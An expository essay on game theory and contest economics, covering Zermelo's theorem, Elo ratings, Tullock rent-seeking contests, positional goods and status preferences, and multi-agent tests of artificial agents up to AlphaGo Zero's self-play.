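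### When perfect play ends in a draw

In chess the players take turns and can see the whole board, so neither needs to randomise to stay unpredictable. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo analysed such games in 1913, considering those with two players, no element of chance and a finite number of possible positions. He counted play that goes on forever as a draw. In every position of such a game, either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can avoid losing.

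Textbooks call this Zermelo's theorem, but Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, show that it was only a minor part of his paper. Zermelo mainly wanted to know how many moves a forced win could take, and he argued that it never takes more moves than the game has positions. Dénes König found a gap in this argument in 1927, and László Kalmár closed it soon afterwards in a paper that also states the three classes clearly. Zermelo's analysis leaves open the possibility that White loses against correct play, although some authors credit him with proving that the player who moves first can't lose.

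For games that always end, the usual proof works backwards. Start by labelling each final position as a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Then take the positions one move from the end. If the player to move can reach a position labelled as a win for that player, give the current position the same label. If every move leads to a win for the opponent, label it a win for the opponent. Otherwise label it a draw. Repeating this step eventually labels the starting position. (Zermelo himself didn't use this method, which according to Schwalbe and Walker seems to appear first in a book by von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern from 1944.)

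Because each label assumes the best available move, no move can improve the label for the player who makes it. A move can only preserve a win or a draw, or turn it into a worse result. If the starting position is a draw, White can win only if Black moves into a lost position. In these games, even a highly skilled player can do better than the value only if the opponent makes a mistake.

However, skill can make the opponent's mistake more likely. The labels treat all drawing moves as equally good, but some are harder for the opponent to answer. A strong player facing a fallible opponent can keep choosing those moves and wait for an error.

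If two agents both want to win a game and both become perfect players, the result depends on the starting position. Suppose they take turns removing one or two coins from a pile, and whoever takes the last coin wins. With nine coins, the second player can force a win by always leaving a multiple of three. With ten, the first player can force a win by taking one coin and then following the same rule. Between perfect players, the size of the pile and the order of play determine who wins. If they toss a coin to decide who starts, each has a 50% chance of winning, and more intelligence wouldn't change those odds.

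Checkers, like noughts and crosses, always ends in a draw when both players play perfectly. When two beginners play, one sometimes blunders and the other wins. If both agents want to win, greater capability can therefore reduce the number who achieve their goal from one to zero. If they only want to avoid losing, it can increase that number from one to two.

Zermelo did not determine which class the starting position of chess belongs to. He wrote that an exact answer would make chess "lose the character of a game at all".

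### Chances between imperfect players

Most competitors are far from perfect, and the better of two imperfect players usually wins without being certain to. Zermelo also worked on this case. In 1929 he introduced a formula for the chance that one player beats another, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry reinvented in 1952 without knowing of his work. The Elo rating system for chess players is essentially a version of it. If a player has a rating of R and the opponent has a rating of Q, the player's expected score is

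E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Q − R)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. For a player rated 2000 who meets one rated 1800, the exponent is −0.5, so E = 1/(1 + 0.316), or about 0.76. The opponent's expected score is the remaining 0.24.

| What changes | Ratings | First player's expected score | Second player's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2000 and 1800 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
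| Both gain 600 points | 2600 and 2400 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Only the second player gains 600 | 2000 and 2400 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Only the first player gains 600 | 2600 and 1800 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| The first gains 600, the second 400 | 2600 and 2200 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| The first gains 600, the second 750 | 2600 and 2550 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

Only the difference between the ratings matters. In the third row, the first player falls from 0.76 to 0.09 without playing any worse. In the fourth, the same player rises to 0.99 through improvement alone. Success therefore depends equally on both players' capabilities, rising with one's own and falling with the opponent's.

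The second row follows from how the model measures skill and is not an empirical finding about chess. In *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, Jerdee and Newman (2023) point out that adding the same amount to every player's score leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Game results within a group therefore can't show whether the whole group has improved. If all chess players became 600 points stronger overnight, their results against one another would look the same. To detect the change, someone would have to test them against an opponent whose strength had not changed, such as an old chess program.

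The formula doesn't predict that equal effort or training will keep rating gaps the same, either. If two players each study for another thousand hours and the weaker one learns faster, the gap narrows and the weaker player's expected score rises. How improvement affects the gaps depends on the game and its players, and the formula only converts the resulting gaps into expected scores.

An expected score also counts a draw as half a win, so it can differ from the chance of winning. A score of 0.76 could come from winning 76% of games and losing the rest, or from winning 60%, drawing 32% and losing 8%. If two equally rated players draw 20% of their games, each wins 40%. If they improve and come to draw 80%, each wins only 10%. Both would then fail far more often at the goal of winning, but their ratings would not reflect this because each would still have an expected score of 0.5.

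### More than two competitors

The guarantee that an optimal strategy provides in a two-player game largely disappears with more players, as *Student of Games* also notes. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails. If one differs from the other two, that player pays each of them one coin, and if all three match, nobody pays. Tossing a fair coin is an equilibrium strategy, meaning that when all three do it, none can gain by switching. They all break even on average.

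Now suppose the first two players secretly agree to make the same random choice each round. The third player differs from them half the time and pays two coins each time, losing an average of one coin per round. No other strategy does better, because the third player can't predict the pair's choice. The other two each gain an average of half a coin per round, although the third has made no mistake. With three or more players, some can do better than break even without anyone making an error, and a player's success can depend on how the others treat one another.

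A simple formula for the chance of winning in a larger field gives each player a strength and divides it by the total strength of all the players:

player's chance = player's strength / total strength

This is the Elo formula again when there are two players and a player rated R has a strength of 10^(R/400). It assumes that the odds between any two players don't depend on who else takes part, which wouldn't hold if some players ganged up on others or had styles that beat particular rivals.

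Suppose one player has a strength of 4 and nine others have a strength of 1 each. The total is 13, so the strong player's chance of winning is 4 in 13, or about 31%. If the nine others double their strength, the total rises to 22 and the strong player's chance falls to 4 in 22, or about 18%. The table compares several ways the field could improve.

| What changes | Strong player's strength | Each rival's strength | Strong player's chance | Each rival's chance |
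|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 1 | 31% | 7.7% |
| Everyone doubles | 8 | 2 | 31% | 7.7% |
| Only the nine double | 4 | 2 | 18% | 9.1% |
| Only the strong player doubles | 8 | 1 | 47% | 5.9% |
| Everyone gains 4 units | 8 | 5 | 15% | 9.4% |

When the nine rivals double their strength, each one's chance rises by only 1.4 percentage points. If just one of them had doubled, its chance would have risen from 7.7% (1 in 13) to 14.3% (2 in 14), so most of the advantage disappears when the other eight make the same improvement. The strong player's chance can also fall when nobody improves. If ninety more players of strength 1 join the contest, it falls to 4 in 103, or about 4%.

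In each row of the table, the ten chances add up to 100%. Whatever the formula, if at most one player can win, the players' chances of winning add up to the chance that somebody wins. That total can't exceed 100%, however capable the players are, and it is less than 100% if the contest can end without a winner.

In a field of ten, the average chance of winning therefore cannot exceed 10%. At most one player can be more likely than not to win, and at most four can have a chance of 25% or more. If there is always a winner, raising one player's chance lowers the combined chance of the others by the same amount. Even when the players' chances stay the same, what they spend on becoming stronger can leave them all worse off.

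### Wider gaps, narrower gaps and luck

If everyone improves and the gaps grow, the result becomes more predictable. In the Elo example, the better player's expected score rises from 0.76 to 0.91 when the gap doubles from 200 to 400 points. The weaker player has gained 400 points and plays much better than before, but their expected score falls from 0.24 to 0.09. If the gaps shrink, the result becomes less predictable. The better player's expected score is 0.64 at a gap of 100 points, 0.57 at 50 points, and 0.5 at zero.

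Jerdee and Newman separate two reasons why a weaker competitor sometimes wins. One is luck built into the game, which they model as if a coin toss decided a share α of all games and skill decided the rest. If α is 0.2 and the better player would win 76% of games on skill, that player wins 10% + 0.8 × 76%, or about 71%. Even an infinitely good player would win only 90%, because they would lose half of the coin tosses.

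The other reason is that the competitors may be close in skill. Jerdee and Newman measure this by the "depth of competition", which is the number of skill levels between a typical pair of competitors. A competitor who is one level above another wins about 73% of the time. They used records of wins and losses to estimate a depth of 0.68 for Scrabble tournaments, 1.17 for online chess and 1.73 for men's international football. If luck plays no part, the better of a typical pair wins about 66% of the time in Scrabble, 76% in chess and 85% in international football.

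Social hierarchies tend to be much deeper. Jerdee and Newman found a depth of 4.25 for computer science departments, compared by how often each hired the other's doctoral graduates, and 6.01 for dominance among wild vervet monkeys. They also found that underdogs in social hierarchies often had some chance of winning that the skill gap couldn't explain. They found little evidence of such luck in most sports and games, where competitors were close enough in skill to explain the upsets.

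Depth depends on the competitors as well as the game. Chess has many levels between a beginner and a grandmaster, but a tournament in which everyone is at least an international master has few. If general improvement brings all competitors close to the same high standard, depth falls and results move towards 50–50, even in chess, which has no dice or cards. Jerdee and Newman reserve the word "luck" for the coin-toss part of a game, but luck in the ordinary sense also decides more of these results. The day's form, or an opening that one player happened to prepare, matters more when the players differ little in skill.

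Longer contests can restore some of the influence of skill. With a 50-point gap and no draws, the better player wins about 57% of single games but finishes ahead in about 91% of 100-game matches, if the result of one game doesn't affect the next. An organiser who wants the best competitor to win can therefore make matches longer as gaps narrow.

Narrower gaps in strength also spread success over more people when a contest is repeated. If the player of strength 4 and the nine of strength 1 compete ten times, an average of 5.9 players win at least once. If all ten are equally strong, the average is 6.5. All ten players can achieve the goal of winning at some point, since each could win one contest. At most one can achieve the goal of winning every time, and in an equal field probably nobody will, because the chance that some player wins all ten contests is one in a billion.

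### The same formula with an opponent that never improves

An absolute goal behaves differently even if we use the same formula. Suppose ten mathematicians each want to prove a theorem, and we treat the theorem as an opponent with a fixed rating of 1800. If each mathematician has a rating of 2000, each has a 76% chance of finding a proof within some period, so on average 7.6 of them succeed. If they all gain 600 points, each has a 99% chance, and on average 9.9 succeed. The theorem doesn't get harder as they improve, and one mathematician's proof doesn't prevent another from finding one.

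If ten equally good chess players compete for a single title and all gain 600 rating points, each has a better chance against an opponent whose skill stays the same. But they play each other, so each still has at most a 10% chance of winning the title. The average number of winners is at most one, as it was before they improved.

The mathematicians would be in the same position if each wanted to be the *first* to prove the theorem. They would all become more likely to find a proof, and would probably find it sooner, but at most one could be first.

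## What contest models say about the cost of competing

The formulas so far took each competitor's strength as given. In most competitions, people use money, time or materials to become stronger, and the losers don't get them back. Economists call this kind of competition a contest, and their models predict how much the competitors will spend and how much of the prize's value will be left after subtracting that spending.

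The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the standard model in 1980 while studying rent-seeking, in which people spend resources to win a favour, such as a monopoly licence, instead of to produce something. In his contest, a player's chance of winning equals their effort divided by everyone's total effort. This is the same formula given earlier for larger fields, with effort in place of strength.

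Let V be the worth of the prize, x one player's effort and Y the total effort of the others, and suppose each unit of effort costs 1. The player's expected gain is

V·x/(x + Y) − x

A little more effort raises the first term at a rate of V·Y/(x + Y)² and costs 1 per unit, so the player does best to add effort until the two are equal. If all n players are alike and choose the same effort, then Y = (n − 1)x and x + Y = nx. The condition becomes V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1, which gives

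x = V(n − 1)/n²

Two players each spend 25 competing for a prize worth 100. Each wins half the time, so each expects to win 50, for a net gain of 25. If one of them spent 30 instead, that player would win 54.5% of the time but expect a net gain of only 24.5.

| Players | Each spends | Total spending | Each expects to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
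| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

Dissipation is the share of the prize's value that the competitors spend in total trying to win it. Here it is (n − 1)/n, which rises from 50% with two players towards 100% as the field grows. All the players would be better off if everyone spent less. If two players spent 1 each, each would still win half the time and keep 49 on average. But either could then spend 9, win 90% of the time and keep 81 on average, so the arrangement wouldn't last without enforcement.

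The table assumes that newcomers don't add to the prize. Hausken's *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* contrasts this with models in which agents also produce what they fight over, so each extra agent makes the prize larger. If each player in Tullock's contest added 100 to the prize, ten players would compete for 1,000, spend 90 each and keep 10 each. That is more than the 1 each would keep if the prize were fixed at 100, but less than the 50 each that two players competing for 200 would keep.

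### Luck makes competing cheaper

In a more general version of the contest, each effort is raised to a power r before the division. When r = 1, a player who makes twice a rival's effort has odds of 2 to 1. When r = 2, the odds are 4 to 1, and when r is close to zero, effort hardly affects the odds. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) describes contests with a low r as noisy.

*Is it really Overdissipation?* (Leininger, 2019) gives each player's equilibrium effort as r·V(n − 1)/n² when r is at most n/(n − 1), where n is the number of players, V is the value of the prize, and r measures how strongly effort affects who wins. Two players competing for a prize worth 100 each spend 12.5 when r = 0.5, 25 when r = 1, and 50 when r = 2, at which point their effort equals their expected winnings. Players therefore spend more when effort decides the winner more reliably. An organiser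 who lengthens matches so that the better competitor wins more often may also cause competitors to put in more effort.

In the extreme case, whoever spends the most is certain to win. No fixed amount is safe, because the rival could spend slightly more. If two players compete for a prize worth 100, each therefore chooses an amount at random between 0 and 100. Each spends 50 on average and wins half the time, so neither expects a net gain. Their combined spending averages 100, though it is sometimes higher.

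Actual lobbying often costs far less than the favour at stake is worth, a puzzle known as the Tullock paradox. One possible explanation is that lobbying is a noisy contest, in which spending only weakly affects who wins. With r = 0.1, two players would spend only 2.5 each.

### When everyone's effort becomes cheaper

The most natural way to model greater capability is as a lower cost of effort. Suppose r = 1 again, and each unit of effort costs the first builder 1 and the second builder 2. The first adds effort until V·x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1, and the second until V·x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = 2. Dividing the second condition by the first gives x₁ = 2x₂, so the builder with the lower cost wins two thirds of the time. Substituting this into the first condition gives x₂ = V/9. For a prize of 100, x₂ is about 11 and x₁ is about 22.

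Both builders spend about 22, because the one who makes half the effort pays twice as much per unit of effort. Milchtaich and Zahojay (2023), in *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest*, derive a general condition which implies that two players spend equal amounts whenever each has a constant cost per unit of effort, even if those costs differ.

| Costs per unit | Efforts | Chances | Each spends | Expected gains |
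|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 22 and 11 | 67% and 33% | 22 | 44 and 11 |
| 0.5 and 1 (both improve) | 44 and 22 | 67% and 33% | 22 | 44 and 11 |
| 1 and 1 (only the weaker improves) | 25 and 25 | 50% and 50% | 25 | 25 and 25 |
| 0.5 and 2 (only the stronger improves) | 32 and 8 | 80% and 20% | 16 | 64 and 4 |

When both builders' costs halve, both double their effort, but the odds, their spending and their expected gains stay the same. Each builder's greater capability only offsets the other's. Others may still benefit if the extra effort is useful in itself, such as building more bridges, but they gain much less if it consists of lobbying.

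Uneven improvement changes total spending, which rises from 44 to 50 when the weaker builder catches up and falls to 32 when the stronger one pulls further ahead. Builders spend more in close contests because a little extra effort is then most likely to change the result.

General improvement can also help both players if the contest might end without a winner. Jia and colleagues describe a version for patent races that adds a constant to the total effort in the denominator. Suppose the constant is 10 and two firms each make an effort of 5. Each has a 25% chance of getting the patent, and half the time neither does. If both double their efforts, each firm's chance rises to one in three. Further effort by both brings each firm's chance closer to 50%, but they can't both exceed 50%.

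### Ratios and differences

Halving both costs leaves the odds unchanged only because Tullock's formula depends on the ratio of the efforts. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, showed which assumptions lead to formulas of this kind. The main one is independence from irrelevant alternatives, the earlier assumption that the odds between two players don't depend on who else competes. It leads to a broad family of formulas in which a player's chance of winning is some function of their effort divided by the sum of that function for all players. Tullock's formula also requires scale invariance, meaning that multiplying every effort by the same number leaves the chances unchanged. *New contest success functions* (2014) explains that replacing scale invariance with translation invariance gives a formula based on differences in effort. Translation invariance means that adding the same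 amount to every effort leaves the chances unchanged.

With two players, the difference form is

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(k(x₂ − x₁)))

where k measures how much a given lead in effort matters. Elo's formula has the same shape, with ratings in place of efforts. The table compares the two forms for a player who makes more effort than a rival, with k = 0.04.

| Efforts | Chance under the ratio form | Chance under the difference form |
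|---|---|---|
| 20 and 10 | 67% | 60% |
| 40 and 20 (both double) | 67% | 69% |
| 70 and 60 (both add 50) | 54% | 60% |

The forms correspond to different kinds of luck. According to Jia and colleagues, one can derive the ratio form by assuming that each player's performance is effort multiplied by a random factor, and the difference form by assuming that it is effort plus a random amount. If luck multiplies effort, doubling both players' efforts also doubles the effect of luck, so the odds stay the same. If luck is added to effort, doubling both efforts widens the gap between them but doesn't change the effect of luck, so the player who makes more effort wins more often than before.

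The choice of form also affects whether anyone competes at all. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that peace can never be an equilibrium under the ratio form. If neither side makes an effort, each has a 50% chance of winning, but the smallest effort by one side would raise its chance to 100%. Yet rivals do sometimes live in peace, and one side sometimes gives in without a fight.

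Both outcomes are possible under the difference form. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, k is 0.04 and both sides value the prize at 100. If neither side is making any effort, one unit of effort raises a side's chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth 1 and costs 1. Later units add less, so neither side gains by starting to compete, and each has an expected payoff of 50. In his other example, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first side spends about 66 and wins 93% of the time. The second spends nothing, because its remaining 7% chance is worth more to it than anything it could gain by fighting.

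Greater capability can upset the peaceful outcome. Suppose the cost of effort halves for both sides in the first example. A side could then make an effort of 44 at a cost of 22 and win 85% of the time, so it would expect to keep 63 instead of 50. Peace is no longer stable, and whatever the two sides spend comes out of the 100 they used to share. Under the ratio form, the same improvement would have left them no worse off.

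Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to suit battles on open ground between fully informed armies that don't tire. He thinks the difference form fits better when the losing side has places to retreat to, or when the winner is tired or poorly informed. A head start also breaks scale invariance. If one player starts with 10 units and both players add an effort of 10, the odds are 20 to 10. If both efforts double, the odds become 30 to 20, so the player without the head start gains when both increase their effort equally.

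### Spending to stay ahead

Tullock's players want to win the prize and keep their money, regardless of how much the other players end up with. Players who want to finish with more than their rivals will spend more. Suppose two players spend 25 each on a prize of 100, and one considers spending 30. This would reduce that player's own expected gain from 25 to 24.5 and the rival's from 25 to 20.5, so it makes sense only for a player who wants the biggest lead rather than the highest gain.

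To find the new equilibrium, suppose each player maximises their own gain minus the average gain of the others. Winning adds V to a player's own gain. Losing adds V to the gain of one of the other n − 1 players, which raises their average by V/(n − 1). The difference between winning and losing is therefore V + V/(n − 1), or V·n/(n − 1), and the players behave as if the prize were worth that much. Putting this into the earlier formula gives

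x = (n − 1)/n² × V·n/(n − 1) = V/n

Together the players spend the whole prize, however many of them there are. If the prize is 100, two players spend 50 each instead of 25, and ten spend 10 each instead of 9. Each player wins V/n on average and spends the same amount, so their expected net gain is zero.

Total spending can even exceed the prize when effort has more influence on who wins. Players who maximise their lead each spend r·V/n, where V is the prize, n is the number of players and r measures how strongly effort affects the chance of winning. With r = 1.5, two players competing for a prize of 100 spend 75 each and expect to lose 25. A player who dropped out would lose nothing, but the rival would then gain 25. A player who cares only about the lead would find that worse than both losing 25.

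As Leininger shows, these players are in a zero-sum game, because their leads always add up to zero. If both cut their spending from 50 to 25, each would have 25 more, but neither would have a bigger lead. Players who want only the lead therefore have no reason to agree to the cut, even though it would save them a combined amount equal to half the prize.

In evolutionary game theory, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if a population that uses it can resist invasion by a few individuals who use another. In 1988 Schaffer adapted the idea to small populations, where a single deviator noticeably affects everyone else's results. In his version, a strategy is stable if no deviator can do better than the others, even by hurting itself and hurting them more. Players who use such a strategy behave as if they were maximising their lead over the others. Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003)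 applied this definition to Tullock's contest in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests* and found that players may spend more than the prize is worth.

In *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences in Contests*, Leininger (2008) matched a player who maximises their lead with one who maximises their own gain. The table, which assumes a prize of 100, lists his result between the two cases in which both players have the same aim.

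| Players | Efforts | Expected gains |
|---|---|---|
| Both maximise their own gain | 25 and 25 | 25 and 25 |
| One maximises the lead, the other their own gain | 44 and 22 | 22 and 11 |
| Both maximise the lead | 50 and 50 | 0 and 0 |

In the mixed match, the player who wants the lead gets twice as much as the rival, but less than the 25 each would have got if neither cared about the lead. Whether such players spread depends on the size of the population. If two contestants come from a population of N, the evolutionarily stable effort is 25·N/(N − 1), which is 50 when N is 2, about 28 when N is 10, and close to 25 when N is 100. In a large population, hurting one rival hardly improves a player's position relative to all the others. Evolution is therefore a reason to expect this behaviour mainly among small groups of rivals. But an agent that already wants a lead over its opponent will spend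 50 against another such agent, whatever the size of the population.

Most people probably care about both their own gain and their lead. Milchtaich and Zahojay's results cover this case too. If the reference group is the single rival, a player with degree of positionality g maximises their own gain minus g times the rival's. If both players do this, each spends 25(1 + g) and expects to keep 25(1 − g). At g = 0.5, each spends 37.5 and keeps 12.5. Negative values of g represent altruism, which reduces the waste. If each player counts half of the other's gain as their own (g = −0.5), each spends 12.5 and keeps 37.5.

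Sano (2009), in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, doubts that the evolutionary argument explains why players spend more than the prize is worth. The argument seems to rely on players imitating whoever is most successful, and Sano finds it implausible that they would do so when they would be better off staying out of the contest. This objection is strong for firms, which can usually leave a market, but weaker for agents that value being ahead for its own sake.

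Leininger instead objects to calling the result overspending. He argues that in nature, a prize comes out of resources the losers could otherwise have had. If the loser of a two-player contest has to hand 100 to the winner, the difference between winning and losing is 200, and the players never spend more than 200 on average. This fairly describes animals fighting over a fixed territory. But if a sponsor offers 100 from outside and two players spend 150 on it, they still lose 50 between them.

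Players can also overspend without spite. People in laboratory contests often spend more than Tullock's model predicts, and overconfidence is one possible reason. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, model players who overestimate how much their effort affects the result. Overconfidence that is moderate relative to the number of players raises effort, and the players can spend more than the prize is worth. Greater overconfidence always attracts more entrants, but beyond some point it lowers effort.

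### Status spending in a richer society

Tullock's contest can also describe neighbours who compete to have the most impressive house. If two neighbours would each pay 100 for first place, the model predicts that each spends 25. If their incomes double and each would now pay 200, each spends 50, which is the same share of income as before for the same one-in-two chance of first place. The share rises if the amount they would pay for first place grows faster than their incomes.

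If only one neighbour becomes richer, the other is worse off. The richer neighbour now values first place at 200, spends 44 and wins two thirds of the time. The other still values first place at 100, spends 22 and expects to gain 11 instead of 25, even though their income buys as much as before.

People often buy status from a seller, such as a maker of luxury cars or an airline that offers priority boarding. Earlier theorists, including Hopkins and Kornienko (2004), studied how consumers choose such goods and how the distribution of income affects them. In *Allocating Positional Goods*, Xiao (2026) instead asks how the goods should be divided among buyers. In his model, a buyer's status is the share of people at lower levels plus half the share at the same level, so average status is always one half.

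Suppose ten people have the same status, and each person's score is the number of people below them plus half the number at their own level, counting themselves. Everyone starts with 5 points. A seller then offers one higher level, and one person buys it. The buyer now has nine people below and is alone at the new level, which gives a score of 9.5. The other nine fall to 4.5 each, so the total is still 50.

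Suppose each point is worth 1 to each of the nine. If one of them also bought the higher level, that person would rise from 4.5 to 9 points, so the seller has to charge 4.5 to deter that purchase. Whether the buyer gains more than the others lose depends on how much the buyer values status.

| Worth of a point to the buyer | Buyer's gain after paying | Combined loss of the other nine | Change in total |
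|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 | −2.25 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 40.5 | 4.5 | +36 |

Xiao finds a similar pattern in a much more general model. If very few people value status far more than everyone else (a thin-tailed distribution), buyers are better off on average when they all share one status level. If some people value status enormously (a heavy-tailed distribution), buyers do better on average when each has a separate rank, because those at the top gain more than those at the bottom lose.

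Returning the money to the buyers changes the comparison. If the payment of 4.5 were divided equally among the other nine, each would get 0.5, which is what their lost status was worth to them. The buyer who paid would still be better off if a point was worth more than 1 to them. Xiao shows that when subsidies are possible, buyers get the greatest total benefit from separate ranks with an equal payment back to everyone.

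A seller of status usually wants revenue, and in many cases earns the most by giving every buyer a different rank and perhaps excluding those who would pay least. But selling a single level always earns at least half as much as the best scheme, so a rule against multiple levels would cost the seller at most half the revenue. This is because everyone who buys the single level gets at least half of the highest possible status, so the seller can charge them half of what they would pay for the top.

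The model also applies when people compete through effort instead of money, as students do when they study for university places. A payment transfers money to the seller, whereas hours spent only on outranking other students are lost. Xiao concludes that coarser grades or admission by lottery would help students on average if the distribution of ability has a thin tail, but would harm them on average if a few students are exceptionally able and find studying much easier. This conclusion counts only the students' own benefits. If studying also makes them more productive, the case for ranking them is stronger.

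### When caring about rank helps

Wanting to outrank others can waste resources even when nobody has to spend anything to compete. *Coordination Mechanisms with Rank-Based Utilities* (Lavie and Tamir, 2025) gives an example in which two users each have a one-hour job to run on one of two identical machines, and both machines run Ann's job before Bob's. If the users only want to finish early, each takes a machine and both finish after an hour. If they mainly want to finish ahead of each other, Ann moves her job to Bob's machine. She still finishes after an hour, but Bob now finishes after two. Bob then moves to the empty machine, Ann follows him, and they keep moving indefinitely.

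The rules of the system can prevent this. If one machine gives priority to Ann and the other to Bob, each uses the machine where they have priority, and neither gains by moving. Lavie and Tamir also find that in larger systems, competition for rank can improve or worsen the overall result. Milchtaich and Zahojay note that spite always hurts both players in the contests they study, but a little mutual spite can benefit both in some models of traffic congestion and of competition between firms.

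*The Evolution of Status Preferences in Anti-Coordination Games* (Staab, 2020) describes a society that is better off because its members care about rank. They meet in pairs for tasks such as hunting, in which one person has to lead and the other follow. For example, the leader might get 3 and the follower 1, but both get nothing if they both try to lead or both wait to follow.

If everyone is identical, nobody can tell who should lead, so people choose at random. In equilibrium, each person tries to lead three quarters of the time. A person who tries to lead gets 3 if the other follows and nothing otherwise, for an average of 3 × 1/4, or 0.75. A person who follows gets 1 if the other leads, for an average of 1 × 3/4, which is also 0.75. If they had some way to decide who leads, the average would be 2, and even a person who always followed would get 1, which is more than the 0.75 that identical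 people average.

People can use differences in wealth to decide who leads and who follows. In Staab's model, everyone starts with the same amount of food but can gamble with it, for example by foraging in unknown territory. The gambles are fair, so they don't increase the average amount of food. By themselves, they make people worse off on average, because a loss does more harm than an equal gain does good. But they also leave people with different amounts of food, so when two people meet, the one with more leads and the other follows.

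Staab proves that refusing to gamble is not evolutionarily stable, and that the stable behaviour matches that of people who care about both consumption and their rank in it. He also proves that a society's total fitness, meaning its members' expected number of offspring, is strictly higher under this behaviour than when nobody gambles and everyone chooses roles at random, because the gain from better coordination exceeds the loss from the gambles.

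This is a counterexample to the claim that status preferences only waste resources. It depends on people needing to take different roles and having no less risky way to assign them. If they could toss a coin before each hunt, or let whoever arrived first lead, they would coordinate equally well without the gambles. Under the ranking, the person with the least food follows in every hunt, and gains only because following is better than fighting over who leads.

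## Tests with artificial agents

Contest models assume that competitors already know how to compete. Experiments with computer programs don't need this assumption, because a researcher can run a program alone, then among rivals, and compare its scores. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) did this with six simple programs in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*.

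The programs moved around a world of nine connected cells. Two scripted characters, Good and Evil, moved through the same cells. Good left positive rewards behind it, and Evil left negative ones. A reward lost half its value at each step until an agent entered its cell and collected it. Agents in the same cell split the reward. A program's score was its average reward per step, on a scale from −1 to 1.

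Three of the programs followed fixed rules. The oracle had access to Good's next move, the follower moved to Good's cell if that cell was next to its own, and the random agent moved at random. The others, Q-learning, SARSA and QV-learning, were standard learning algorithms. They start with no information about the world and build up a table of which actions bring rewards in which situations.

| Agents in the world | Scores of the learning programs |
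|---|---|
| One learner alone | Close to the follower's score of just over 0.5 after 10,000 steps |
| All six programs | No better than the random agent, which scored slightly below 0 |
| Three learners and the random agent | Below 0.02 after 10,000 steps |
| Three learners | About 0.2 for Q-learning and SARSA and 0.1 for QV-learning after 100,000 steps |

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues attribute the learners' poor results among all six programs mainly to the size of the learners' tables. Each extra agent, even the random one, made the world harder to learn because it could be in any of nine cells. Two other agents multiply the number of possible situations by up to 81, and five multiply it by up to 59,049. The oracle's success in taking rewards seems to explain little, since the follower still collected a good share and the learners did hardly any better without the oracle and the follower.

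The line-ups differed in size as well as skill, and the learners mostly failed because they couldn't cope with a crowded world. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a program's score falls as its rivals become more intelligent. A cleaner test would keep the number of rivals fixed and change only their skill.

Scarcity also limited the scores. Good left one new reward per step, worth at most 1, so three agents could not average more than a third each. The three learners' scores added up to about 0.5, close to what one learner achieved alone. Their task was to collect rewards, not to collect more than the others, so they were in the same position as the families who wanted beachfront houses.

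In a cooperative version, every agent received the average of all the rewards, so their interests no longer conflicted. The learners still did badly when all six programs took part. When the only other program was the random agent, they did worse than when they competed, because the shared average made it harder to tell whether a particular move was good. The three learners by themselves did slightly better than when they competed, and SARSA benefited most.

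### Competitive intelligence as a relative property

A program's score in a world with other agents depends on which agents they are, which makes its intelligence hard to measure. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2014) includes this dependence in its definition of social intelligence. It defines competitive social intelligence as the ability to perform as well as possible when other agents compete for the same rewards, and cooperative social intelligence as that ability when the other agents share the rewards.

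In simplified form, their measure of the social intelligence of an agent a is

S(a) = Σ w(E)·w(L)·R(a, E, L)

Here E is an environment, L is a line-up of other agents, and R is the average reward that agent a gets in E with L. The weights w set how much each environment and line-up counts, and the sum covers all combinations. Social intelligence is a relative property because S(a) is undefined until someone chooses the other agents and their weights. For example, suppose two programs each face weak and strong rivals in a single environment.

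| | Score against weak rivals | Score against strong rivals | S if 90% of rivals are weak | S if 90% are strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Program B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Program A is more socially intelligent than program B when most rivals are weak and less so when most are strong, even though neither program has changed. For example, A might be good at exploiting mistakes, while B plays safely.

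If every environment is zero-sum and each agent takes each role equally often, a population's average score against itself is zero. The members can all become better players, but their average S stays at zero unless someone tests them against outsiders.

Rewards can be zero-sum even when the agents can't affect each other's actions. In an example from Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, two agents try to escape from identical but separate mazes, and the examiner adjusts their scores so that they add up to zero. The researchers don't regard this as a social test, because neither agent can respond to the other. But if each agent's goal is to get the higher score, those goals conflict as completely as they would in a shared maze.

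Choosing suitable rivals is difficult because the examiner first needs to know how intelligent they are. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues discuss a proposed solution called the Darwin-Wallace distribution. It starts with a population of mostly very simple agents, lets them interact, and replaces agents with a probability that depends on their past rewards. Each repetition should produce a more demanding population, so an agent that never changed would tend to score lower over time.

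### Training against copies

Self-play also provides rivals that improve, but the rivals are copies of the program being trained. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program for the board game Go that began with random moves and learned only from games against itself. At regular intervals, the newest version played 400 games against the best version so far and replaced it after winning more than 55% of them. Whichever version was kept then played both sides in the next round of training games.

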